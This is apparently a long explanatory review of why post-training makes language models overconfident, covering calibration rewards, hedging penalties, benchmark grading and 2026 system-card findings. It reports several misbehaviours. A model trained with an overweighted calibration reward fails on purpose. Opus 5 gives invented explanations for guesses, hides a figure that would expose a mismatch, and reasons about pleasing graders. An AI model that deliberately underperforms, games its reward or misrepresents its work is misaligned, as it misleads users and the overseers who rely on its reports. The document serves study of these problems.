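$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R_{\text{better, high}} - R_{\text{better, low}}\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R_{\text{worse, low}} - R_{\text{worse, high}}\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model prefers high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones.

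PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence $s$ from a response, has the reward model score the rest, and compares this score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. The language model receives

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. A response that scores 0.5 receives 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%.

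The table gives the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Question set | ECE: PPO | ECE: PPO-M | ECE: PPO-C | AUROC: PPO | AUROC: PPO-M | AUROC: PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.502 | 0.570 | 0.534 |
| SciQ | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.589 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 0.582 | 0.557 | 0.584 |
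| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.486 |
| Object counting | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.523 | 0.531 |
| Professional subjects (MMLU) | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 0.526 |

Both repairs lowered ECE on every set, and accuracy and general conversational ability stayed about the same. But AUROC remained close to 0.5, so the models mostly lowered their confidence on right and wrong answers alike. The PPO-C formula may partly explain this. The reward is linear in $s$, so a model does best by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average. The formula doesn't make 60% the best figure to state for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

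A version of PPO-M for DPO did better. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, it cut Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.418 to 0.189 and raised AUROC from 0.525 to 0.718. None of these methods needs an answer key, so they can be used on open-ended questions. But they rely on the reward model's scores to judge which answers are better, so if the reward model gives an agreeable falsehood a high score, training will reward high confidence in it.

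### A penalty for hedging

Every response in Leng and colleagues' comparison carried either a high or a low confidence score, so the result could reflect a reward for high confidence or a penalty for low confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) also tested plain wording. They paired questions about capital cities with phrases that chatbots often use to introduce an answer, then scored the pairs with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

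These scores show a penalty for hedging more than a reward for emphasis, since emphatic phrases also scored well below plain ones. The test covered one reward model and one kind of question, but only the wording varied, so worse answers can't explain the low score for hedges.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the penalty in four sets of comparisons used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that human raters are biased against uncertainty. The difference in hedging is small, though, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they answered the question less well.

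The same researchers compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The base model and the supervised model used more hedges than emphatic phrases when asked to express their certainty, while the RLHF model used more emphatic phrases. A penalty on hedging could cause this change, even if the reward model scores plain wording highest, because it makes emphatic phrases more rewarding relative to hedges.

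Penalizing hedges is also enough to make a chatbot sound sure of itself, because people rely on plain answers about as often as emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States questions about obscure capitals and the opening words of an imaginary assistant's replies, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain and emphatic replies nearly 90% of the time, but when the reply was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

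### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, blames a different incentive, the way developers grade their models. It begins with the reason that pre-training favours calibration. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to real text. Let $A$ be the set of all responses whose probability under the model is above some threshold. They make up a share $p(A)$ of the training data and a share $\hat p(A)$ of what the model would generate. If every probability in $A$ is multiplied by $s$ and the whole distribution is then renormalised, the cross-entropy changes by

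$$\log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr) - p(A)\log s.$$

At $s = 1$, the slope of this expression is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$. If the model gives these responses 80% of its probability but they make up only 70% of the data, the slope is 0.1, so making $s$ slightly smaller lowers the loss. Only when the two shares match does a slight change in $s$ no longer lower the loss. This condition is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold, but it explains why a base model tends to be calibrated without explicit training for it. Reinforcement learning instead maximises a reward, and an ordinary reward has no term that makes the two shares match.

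The paper reprints OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 to illustrate this contrast. The paper's explanation of what goes wrong in post-training is about guessing, and the plots don't test it because GPT-4 could not decline to answer.

Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing, so a model that always admits ignorance will score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine graded this way. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" might score below an answer that contains false statements.

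Reinforcement learning on checkable answers often uses the same right-or-wrong grading as its reward, so the incentive to guess can act on a model directly as well as through developers' choice of which model to release. But this grading doesn't favour high stated confidence, because a model that guesses and adds "I'm 30% sure" scores the same as one that guesses and claims to be certain. It therefore explains why models guess, but it contributes to overconfident wording only by failing to correct it.

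### Telling the model what an error costs

The researchers propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, a misprint for 3.)

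In a later version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error evidently doesn't make it good at judging how likely it is to be right.

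The proposal is meant to change what developers reward, and Kalai and colleagues also tested whether it would. They had each of four models answer every question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under grading with stated penalties, the method improved all four models' scores. It also scored higher when errors carried no penalty, but in that condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

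The *Nature* paper says that models that don't hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated", which could confuse readers because the paper aims to make models abstain when they are unsure. Here, "calibrated" means that the text a model generates matches the patterns in the text it learned from. If most web pages that mention an obscure person's birthday give a date, a model that always replies "I don't know" departs from that pattern and is miscalibrated in this sense. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the more usual sense, in which its confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right.

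### Rewarding the true probability

A more direct remedy is to make stated confidence part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$\text{correctness} - (q - \text{correctness})^2,$$

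where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score of a single answer. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best expected score goes to a forecaster who states the true probability.

To see this, let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right. With probability $p$ the reward is $1 - (1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $-q^2$. The expected reward is therefore

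$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is never positive and is zero only when $q = p$, so a model earns the most by honestly reporting its chance of being right. An honest model earns $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a reward that also scores stated confidence averages 0.20 when the model claims certainty and 0.36 when it claims 60% confidence. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.60 either way. MIT EECS's article on the work, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, quotes Damani's explanation that standard training gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty".

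RLCR is closely related to the threshold proposal. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that averaging the threshold test over many values of $t$ produces a reward under which stating the true probability is a best choice. Suppose a model sits the test with a random threshold and answers whenever its stated confidence is above it. If lower thresholds are more common, with density $2(1-t)$, the average score for a right answer is

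$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

and for a wrong answer it is

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2.$$

These are exactly the two RLCR rewards.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

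| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness reward didn't worsen ECE on HotpotQA itself, because accuracy rose so much. But accuracy and ECE add up to 1 and AUROC is 0.50, so the model must have claimed near-certainty for nearly every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by only about one point. It changes the confidence that users see, whereas a temperature correction only changes how researchers read the probabilities. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with ECE falling from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy almost unchanged.

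Most of the gain came from the reward. When the researchers prompted the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that analysis, its ECE was 0.09.

The correctness-trained model also seems to have kept useful information that its stated confidence did not reflect. The average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence. This fits the earlier evidence that post-training mainly damages how models express uncertainty.

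### Problems with calibration rewards

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. Damani and colleagues also found that models sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. Later tests found more problems, some of which come from the choice of formula.

A calibration reward with too much weight can teach a model to fail on purpose. If the squared penalty in RLCR counts double, a model that honestly reports its chance of success $p$ earns $p - 2p(1-p)$ on average. At $p = 0.3$ this is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan and colleagues show that, with the double penalty, deliberate failure earns more whenever $p$ is below one-half. With the original weight an honest model earns $p^2$, so trying to answer correctly never earns less than failing on purpose.

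Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct support this. When the reward was the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets, because a model that is always wrong and assigns its answers zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. With the double penalty, accuracy on a modified HotpotQA was 9.6% on the hardest questions and 53.0% on the easiest, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% for a correctness reward. Accuracy collapsed completely on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but hardly changed on an easier set. RLCR's original weighting did about as well as the correctness reward on most sets but lost roughly two points on DeepMath.

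Some models that gave up wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues count this as a wrong answer, but a user might prefer it to a guess that is probably false. The collapse on DeepMath went well beyond useful caution, since training with a correctness reward gave 53% accuracy on the easier problems there.

A model's stated confidence can remain uninformative even when the reward formula is sound. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve, because the model shifted among a few high values until its average confidence about matched its accuracy. On a harder mathematics test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one,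 but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues trace this to how reinforcement learning explores. A model learns only from responses it generates, and they prove that training pushes it towards a confidence value in proportion to how often it already gives that value. If the model gives "60%" once in a thousand answers, training can barely reinforce that value even where it would be ideal. Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise, possibly because missing paragraphs gave their model an obvious sign of when its confidence should be lower.

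The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and label each response with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a label of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The labels average 60%, which matches the success rate, but they also teach the model to separate right answers from wrong ones. The training set includes equal numbers of responses for each label, so the model learns to use the whole scale. Across 16 test sets and five reinforcement-learning methods, starting from CalibSFT improved both calibration and AUROC, while accuracy stayed similar.

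Other groups are still changing the rewards themselves. *UCPO*, a 2026 conference paper, scores definite and uncertain responses separately to prevent models from exploiting rewards for uncertainty. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses both the confidence a model expresses while reasoning and its final confidence figure, and aims to avoid a substantial loss of accuracy. Tan, Wang and Damani and their colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well calibration rewards work in the largest commercial systems.

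### Whether developers have a commercial reason to fix it

Calibrated confidence is useful to businesses that use models to make decisions. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Amazon, calls it essential for safe operation because it shows staff when to trust or override a model. Wang and colleagues used it for model routing, in which a system sends a question to a stronger, more expensive model when the first one is unsure. This can save money because the expensive model handles only part of the work.

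Better calibration can also raise accuracy. Damani and colleagues had their RLCR model answer each question several times and found that weighting the answers by stated confidence was more accurate than a simple majority vote. RLCR responses averaged 249 tokens on HotpotQA, compared with 92 for the model trained for correctness, but only 113 without the written analysis of uncertainty.

Overconfidence may also drive users away in the long run. In a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people played 50 rounds with the imaginary assistant and learned after each round whether relying on it had been right. When it made five emphatic errors in the first 20 rounds, people made the right choice only 86% of the time in the later rounds, even though its wording had become reliable. When it made five unnecessary hedges instead, they recovered to 98%. But most chatbot users aren't told after each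 answer whether it was right, so they may not notice the errors that would make them trust it less.

The incentives against correcting overconfidence are more immediate. Developers advertise benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues write that a loss of accuracy "impedes adoption" of methods that reduce hallucination. They note that OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it abstains more often. More capable models won't remove this conflict. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. Preference ratings may add to the pressure if customers mark down hedged answers as much as the OpenAssistant reward model does.

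The case for a commercial motive to improve calibration is therefore strongest where customers can act on a confidence figure, such as by sending doubtful cases to an employee. It is weaker for consumer chatbots, where a hedge may make a product look less capable than its rivals. The evidence on both sides is indirect, because these studies measure benchmark scores, ratings and choices in a game, not sales or lost customers. OpenAI's researchers want to change the benchmarks the whole field uses, which suggests that they expect a developer who acts alone to be at a disadvantage.

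## Overconfidence in developers' reports of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports that in "a surprising number of cases" the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made slightly more false factual claims than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although it got more questions right. These results come from separate tests, neither of which compares confidence with accuracy as OpenAI's GPT-4 plots did.

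### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

Anthropic found the confident guesses by reviewing Opus 5's training. In each attempt at a task during reinforcement learning, the model writes private reasoning and then a final answer. Software built on Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million attempts from the last phase of training, then condensed the summaries to find recurring patterns. Claude models also read about 400 attempts in full, and a person checked the claims that seemed noteworthy. The clearest worrying pattern was that final answers were more confident than the reasoning could support, mostly in mathematics.

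One published example is a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, Opus 5 recalls that the usual answer to this kind of puzzle is B, notes that the pattern isn't clear, and chooses B. In its answer to the user, it writes that only one option keeps the diagonals on the faces consistent when folded. The reasoning shows no check of the diagonals, so the explanation is invented as well as overconfident.

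The evidence of doubt is the wording of the model's reasoning, which doesn't give a probability. A model might write "I'll go with B" whether B has a 30% or an 80% chance of being right. Anthropic also doesn't report how often these answers were right. If the usual answer to a familiar puzzle is right 90% of the time, a model can reasonably state it with confidence, though the invented explanation still misleads the user.

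In rarer cases, the final answer differed from the one the reasoning had reached. When Opus 5 had to estimate how likely some code was to compile, it settled on 0.85 several times and then submitted 0.82. The difference is trivial, but it shows that the written reasoning doesn't fully determine the answer, which is a problem for any method that infers a model's doubt from its reasoning.

Anthropic gives no rate for the confident guesses and no comparison with earlier models, so readers can't tell what "surprising" means. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5's use inside the company, where fewer than 0.01% of responses seriously misrepresented the calculation behind them. In one, the model calculated a company's working capital as 3,300, which was not among the options. It chose 3,600 and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch. Ordinary overconfidence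 is probably much more common than such serious misrepresentation.

People who tried Opus 5 before its release, inside and outside Anthropic, also complained of overconfident claims. Some of the claims rested on made-up data, and internal users described "theatrical retractions" afterwards. Anthropic then used another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card with internal discussions. According to its review, the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 retracted confident claims, which suggested that the problem was worse than usual. Anthropic revised the card after the review, but the published section on pilot use still describes the problem without giving figures.

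### A test of overconfidence that missed the problem

In the one test in the card that Anthropic calls "Overconfidence", a user asks for the exact command to run an unfamiliar program and supplies a colleague's example, which wouldn't work. The model should read the program's documentation before it runs anything that could change the system. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on a scale of 1 to 5, higher than any earlier Claude model.

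This result is compatible with the complaints from users. A model that can look up the answer needs only the habit of checking, whereas the cube puzzle gave Opus 5 no way to resolve its doubt. A month earlier, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 a more relevant version of the test, in which the model had no documentation and the right response was to admit that it didn't know. Mythos 5 did so every time. The Opus 5 card covers only the version with documentation.

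Anthropic doesn't explain what caused the confident guesses. Training is a plausible cause, since rewards based only on whether an answer is right encourage guessing. Anthropic also observed Opus 5 using cues in a problem to guess what kind of problem or grader it faced. But in a separate set of simulated conversations, Opus 5 reasoned about pleasing a grader much less than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether guesses like the one on the cube puzzle earned a reward, which would help identify the cause.

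There is some evidence that the model's activations reflected that it lacked grounds for its claims. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions, mostly on an early version of Opus 5. When the model was inventing facts, the descriptions often identified them as fabrications. This fits the earlier finding that probes can detect uncertainty that models don't express. The evidence is weaker than results from a probe tested against known answers, because Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and the tool's descriptions may be wrong.

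The card's only remedy is a plan to develop new ways of measuring overconfidence. Anthropic's next card, published less than six weeks later, has no overconfidence test in its honesty section.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

The finding about false factual claims comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that models must answer without searching the web. Anthropic graded each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention, then calculated a net score by subtracting the share of incorrect answers from the share of correct ones. Opus 5 scored 0.49. Its accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, and its rate of wrong answers was 6 points higher.

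Opus 5 therefore abstained on about 17 fewer questions per 100 than Opus 4.8, and its net score rose by about 0.05. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful errors are. The net score adds one point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so with 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per 100 questions, Opus 5 gains 5 points over Opus 4.8. If a wrong answer deducted three points, Opus 5 would instead score 7 points lower. Opus 4.8 scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times the credit for a right one, as it might be for someone looking up a drug dose.

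The published figures also imply that a larger share of answers were wrong for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 must have left at least 17% of the questions unanswered, and its net score was about 0.44, so at most about 24% of its answers were wrong. Per 100 questions, Opus 5 gave 17 more answers in total and 6 more wrong answers, or 35% of the increase. Because 35% is above the highest error rate Opus 4.8 could have had, the overall error rate must have risen.

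Opus 5's additional errors could come from a lower confidence threshold for answering, so these results don't show that it is worse calibrated. A model can raise its expected net score by answering whenever its chance of being correct is above only 50%. To tell whether the cause is a lower threshold or poorer judgement, Anthropic would have to record the model's confidence in each answer as well as the result.

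The shift towards answering had begun with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release, published in June, reports results on four sets of factual questions, including AA-Omniscience and a multilingual set from Google. Mythos 5 had a higher net score than Opus 4.8 on all four, but Opus 4.8 had the lowest error rate of any model tested on three. Anthropic explains that Opus 4.8 had improved on earlier models mainly by abstaining when unsure, whereas Mythos 5 improved by getting more answers right.

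Two other tests in the June card are more revealing because knowing more facts doesn't help a model pass them. One uses 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file or use another tool it doesn't have. The other uses 500 prompts that refer to something missing, such as a file that was never attached. In both tests, the model should point out the problem instead of making up a result.

| Model | No invented result, missing tool | No invented content, missing reference |
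|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's results to its inclination to attempt an answer, which also helped it on factual questions. On those questions, it gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. When an attachment is missing, an attempt can't produce a right answer, so the inclination only does harm.

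Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained even less often than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly below Mythos 5's, though within the margin of error, so it gained roughly one wrong answer for every extra right one. With a penalty of more than one point per error, Mythos 5 would probably have scored higher.

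Some measures improved. In an automated audit of simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to misrepresent what a user had given it or falsely claim to have finished a task. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The rise in wrong answers is clearest when the most capable models answer from memory.

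Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, uses the word "calibrated" more loosely. It calls Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because, in an exercise where teams used the model for biological research, it overestimated how new small variations on existing work were (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This is a judgement about the quality of the model's research advice, with no probabilities to compare with outcomes, but it describes a kind of overconfidence that multiple-choice tests can't detect.

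### How these tests differ from the GPT-4 plots

OpenAI's plots compared the probabilities a model assigned to answer letters with its accuracy, before and after post-training. Anthropic's 2026 tests are closer to what a user experiences, because they cover whether a model answers, whether it is right and how it explains itself. But marking a response right, wrong or abstained does not record how confident the model was, so nobody can calculate an expected calibration error (ECE) from these results.

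Anthropic's factual tests in the June, July and September cards also compare finished models with earlier finished models, rather than with their own base models. If post-training had made both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 overconfident by 15 percentage points, comparing the two would show no change, while comparing either with its own base model would show the whole loss. A change between releases could come from new pre-training data, different post-training or a different threshold for answering.

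Anthropic could make the missing comparison fairly easily. It already interviews versions of a model at regular intervals during post-training for its research on model welfare. It could find out when calibration changed by giving the same versions, and the base model, a few thousand multiple-choice questions. Outsiders can't do this because Claude's base models aren't public, and they need special permission to get even the finished models' token probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used non-public access to obtain some of these probabilities for its work on Mythos 5.

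### Outside tests of released models

Artificial Analysis, which created AA-Omniscience, also ranks models by their results on it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy and on the overall index, which balances factual recall against invented answers. It ranked 15th on non-hallucination rate, which measures how often a model declines to answer instead of answering wrongly.

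That last ranking puts models that know a lot at a disadvantage, because it counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. If one gets 40 right and declines 50, its rate is 10 out of 60, or 17%. If the other gets 80 right and declines 10, its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Fable 5's low rank is good evidence that it often guesses when it doesn't know, but it doesn't mean that 14 models gave fewer wrong answers. DeepLearning.AI's later article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5 and weaker at recalling facts.

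Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, comes closer to measuring calibration directly. Scale AI, which helps run the exam, calculates a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error from each model's stated confidence and publishes it alongside accuracy. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the results as of 18 February 2026, before Opus 5 or any of the Fable models were released.

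| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (RMS, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

With errors of around 50 points, all of these models must have stated far more confidence than their answers deserved. Higher accuracy explains much of why the errors are smaller near the top of the table, though. A model that always claimed 90% confidence would have an error of 84 points at 6% accuracy and 44 points at 46%.

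Gemini's accuracy was over 11 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's, which should have made its calibration error smaller, but the error was larger. If each model's overconfidence was constant across its answers, Gemini's average stated confidence was about 96% and Opus 4.6's about 80%. Gemini probably claimed to be sure more readily than Opus 4.6 did.

Mistakes in the exam's answer key inflate these errors somewhat, because a model that confidently gives the true answer counts as overconfident when the key is wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly confirmed this. But the estimate covers only two subjects, so these mistakes can't account for most of a 50-point gap.

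Models are occasionally underconfident. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes four forecasts by a system built on Opus 4.6. Expert auditors found that the system had worked out the right answer each time, then assigned it a probability that didn't fit its analysis. There was a similar mismatch when Opus 5 submitted 0.82 after settling on 0.85.

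## What users could and could not see

OpenAI found GPT-4's calibration loss by testing its own model, and most people who used GPT-4 had no way to find it. But outsiders could have made the discovery too. At least one outside group had GPT-4's base version in 2023, and any software developer with an OpenAI account could have run a similar comparison on the company's older models. Researchers and forecasting enthusiasts noticed OpenAI's finding, but the wider public mostly didn't.

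### What the measurement required

To repeat OpenAI's comparison, a researcher needs the base and post-trained versions of a model, token probabilities from both, many questions with known answers, and a reason to compare them. The table shows who had these for GPT-4 in 2023. Here, "developers" means people whose own software sent requests to OpenAI's models through its API (application programming interface).

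| Requirement | OpenAI | Microsoft's medical study | Developers | ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's base version | Yes | Yes | Not on general sale | No |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Yes, at least for the released model | Released model only, from 15 December | No |
| Questions with known answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, from public tests | Yes, from public tests |
| A reason to compare the versions | Yes | Yes, for accuracy | Rarely | No |

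At launch, OpenAI offered the post-trained model to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and, through a waitlist, to developers. Developers could use it only through the chat interface, which did not return logprobs. One developer complained about this in *Is logprobs being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI added logprobs on 15 December 2023, nine months after the launch, according to its *Changelog*. Developers could then request the log-probability of each token in a reply and of up to five likely tokens at each position, which is usually enough to cover four answer letters. They could make a plot like OpenAI's for the post-trained model, but they still had no base model to compare it with.

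Four researchers at Microsoft and one at OpenAI probably had what they needed to detect the calibration loss when they wrote *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. They had GPT-4's base version, answer probabilities for the released model and 2,549 exam questions, and they stressed that calibration is critical in medicine. But they compared the base and released versions only on accuracy, and they compared GPT-4's calibration only with GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5, so they may have seen no reason to look for a loss.

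Their accuracy results help to interpret OpenAI's plots. The base model generally did 3 to 5 percentage points better than the released one. On six medical and biological subjects from MMLU, the exam OpenAI used, the base model averaged 89.3% without solved examples and the released model 87.0%. Lower accuracy could therefore explain some of the rise in GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a perfectly calibrated model became 3 points less accurate while its confidence stayed the same. Its ECE over all four options would be about

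$$0.25 \times 0.03 + 0.75 \times 0.01 = 0.015.$$

OpenAI's figure rose by 0.067, so a drop in accuracy of this size would explain less than a quarter of it.

Before GPT-4 came out, developers could also have looked for the effect by putting MMLU questions to OpenAI's earlier models. The older completions interface returned logprobs for a base model (davinci), a supervised one (text-davinci-002) and one trained with RLHF (text-davinci-003). Zhou and colleagues later used these three to study hedging. OpenAI probably built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so comparing them would not have isolated the effect of RLHF, but a large loss of calibration should have been visible.

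Outsiders mainly lacked the access they needed to measure the effect in GPT-4, but most had no reason to look for it in other models either. Anthropic had published its RLHF result in 2022, but only in one paragraph of a long paper about base models. After OpenAI's report, outside researchers compared open models before and after RLHF within the year.

### Developers who depended on logprobs

Some businesses used logprobs in their products and noticed at once when the chat interface left them out. In *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, a developer calls them "extremely important for us". Another spent half a day rebuilding software for GPT-4 before discovering that logprobs weren't available, and a third was considering a move to open-source models. In *Logprobs in ChatCompletion?*, a developer who had used logprobs to process the output of a fine-tuned model writes that "my solution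 is now useless". OpenAI's staff replied that they were working on it, and both threads end with the December release. Five days after the release, OpenAI published a guide, *Using logprobs* (2023).

These developers complained that the numbers were missing, not that they had become less accurate. Even so, a business of this kind was better placed than most to notice a calibration loss. A company might, for example, use a model to sort customer emails and send any email labeled with less than 90% confidence to an employee. If it switched to an overconfident model, fewer emails would go to the employee and more of the automatic labels would be wrong. The company would see the drop in emails right away, but might welcome it as a sign of a better model. It would discover the extra errors only by checking a sample of the high-confidence labels.

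### Access in 2026

Developers have since lost some of this access. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used logprobs from GPT-4o to score confidence had to drop them when switching to GPT-5 mini. A reply explains that none of OpenAI's reasoning models, starting with o1-preview in 2024, had offered them.

Some later models return logprobs if the developer turns reasoning off, but not consistently. *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes requests for logprobs that returned an empty list whenever the developer also required the answer in a fixed data format. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a request for 20 alternatives per token worked with GPT-5.4 but failed with GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o in the API on 14 January 2027.

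Turning reasoning off also changes what the test measures. When a model writes out its reasoning, it has usually reached an answer before it gives the final letter, so the probability of that letter may be close to 100% whether or not the reasoning is sound. The letter probabilities may be more informative with reasoning off, but many customers avoid using the model that way for difficult questions.

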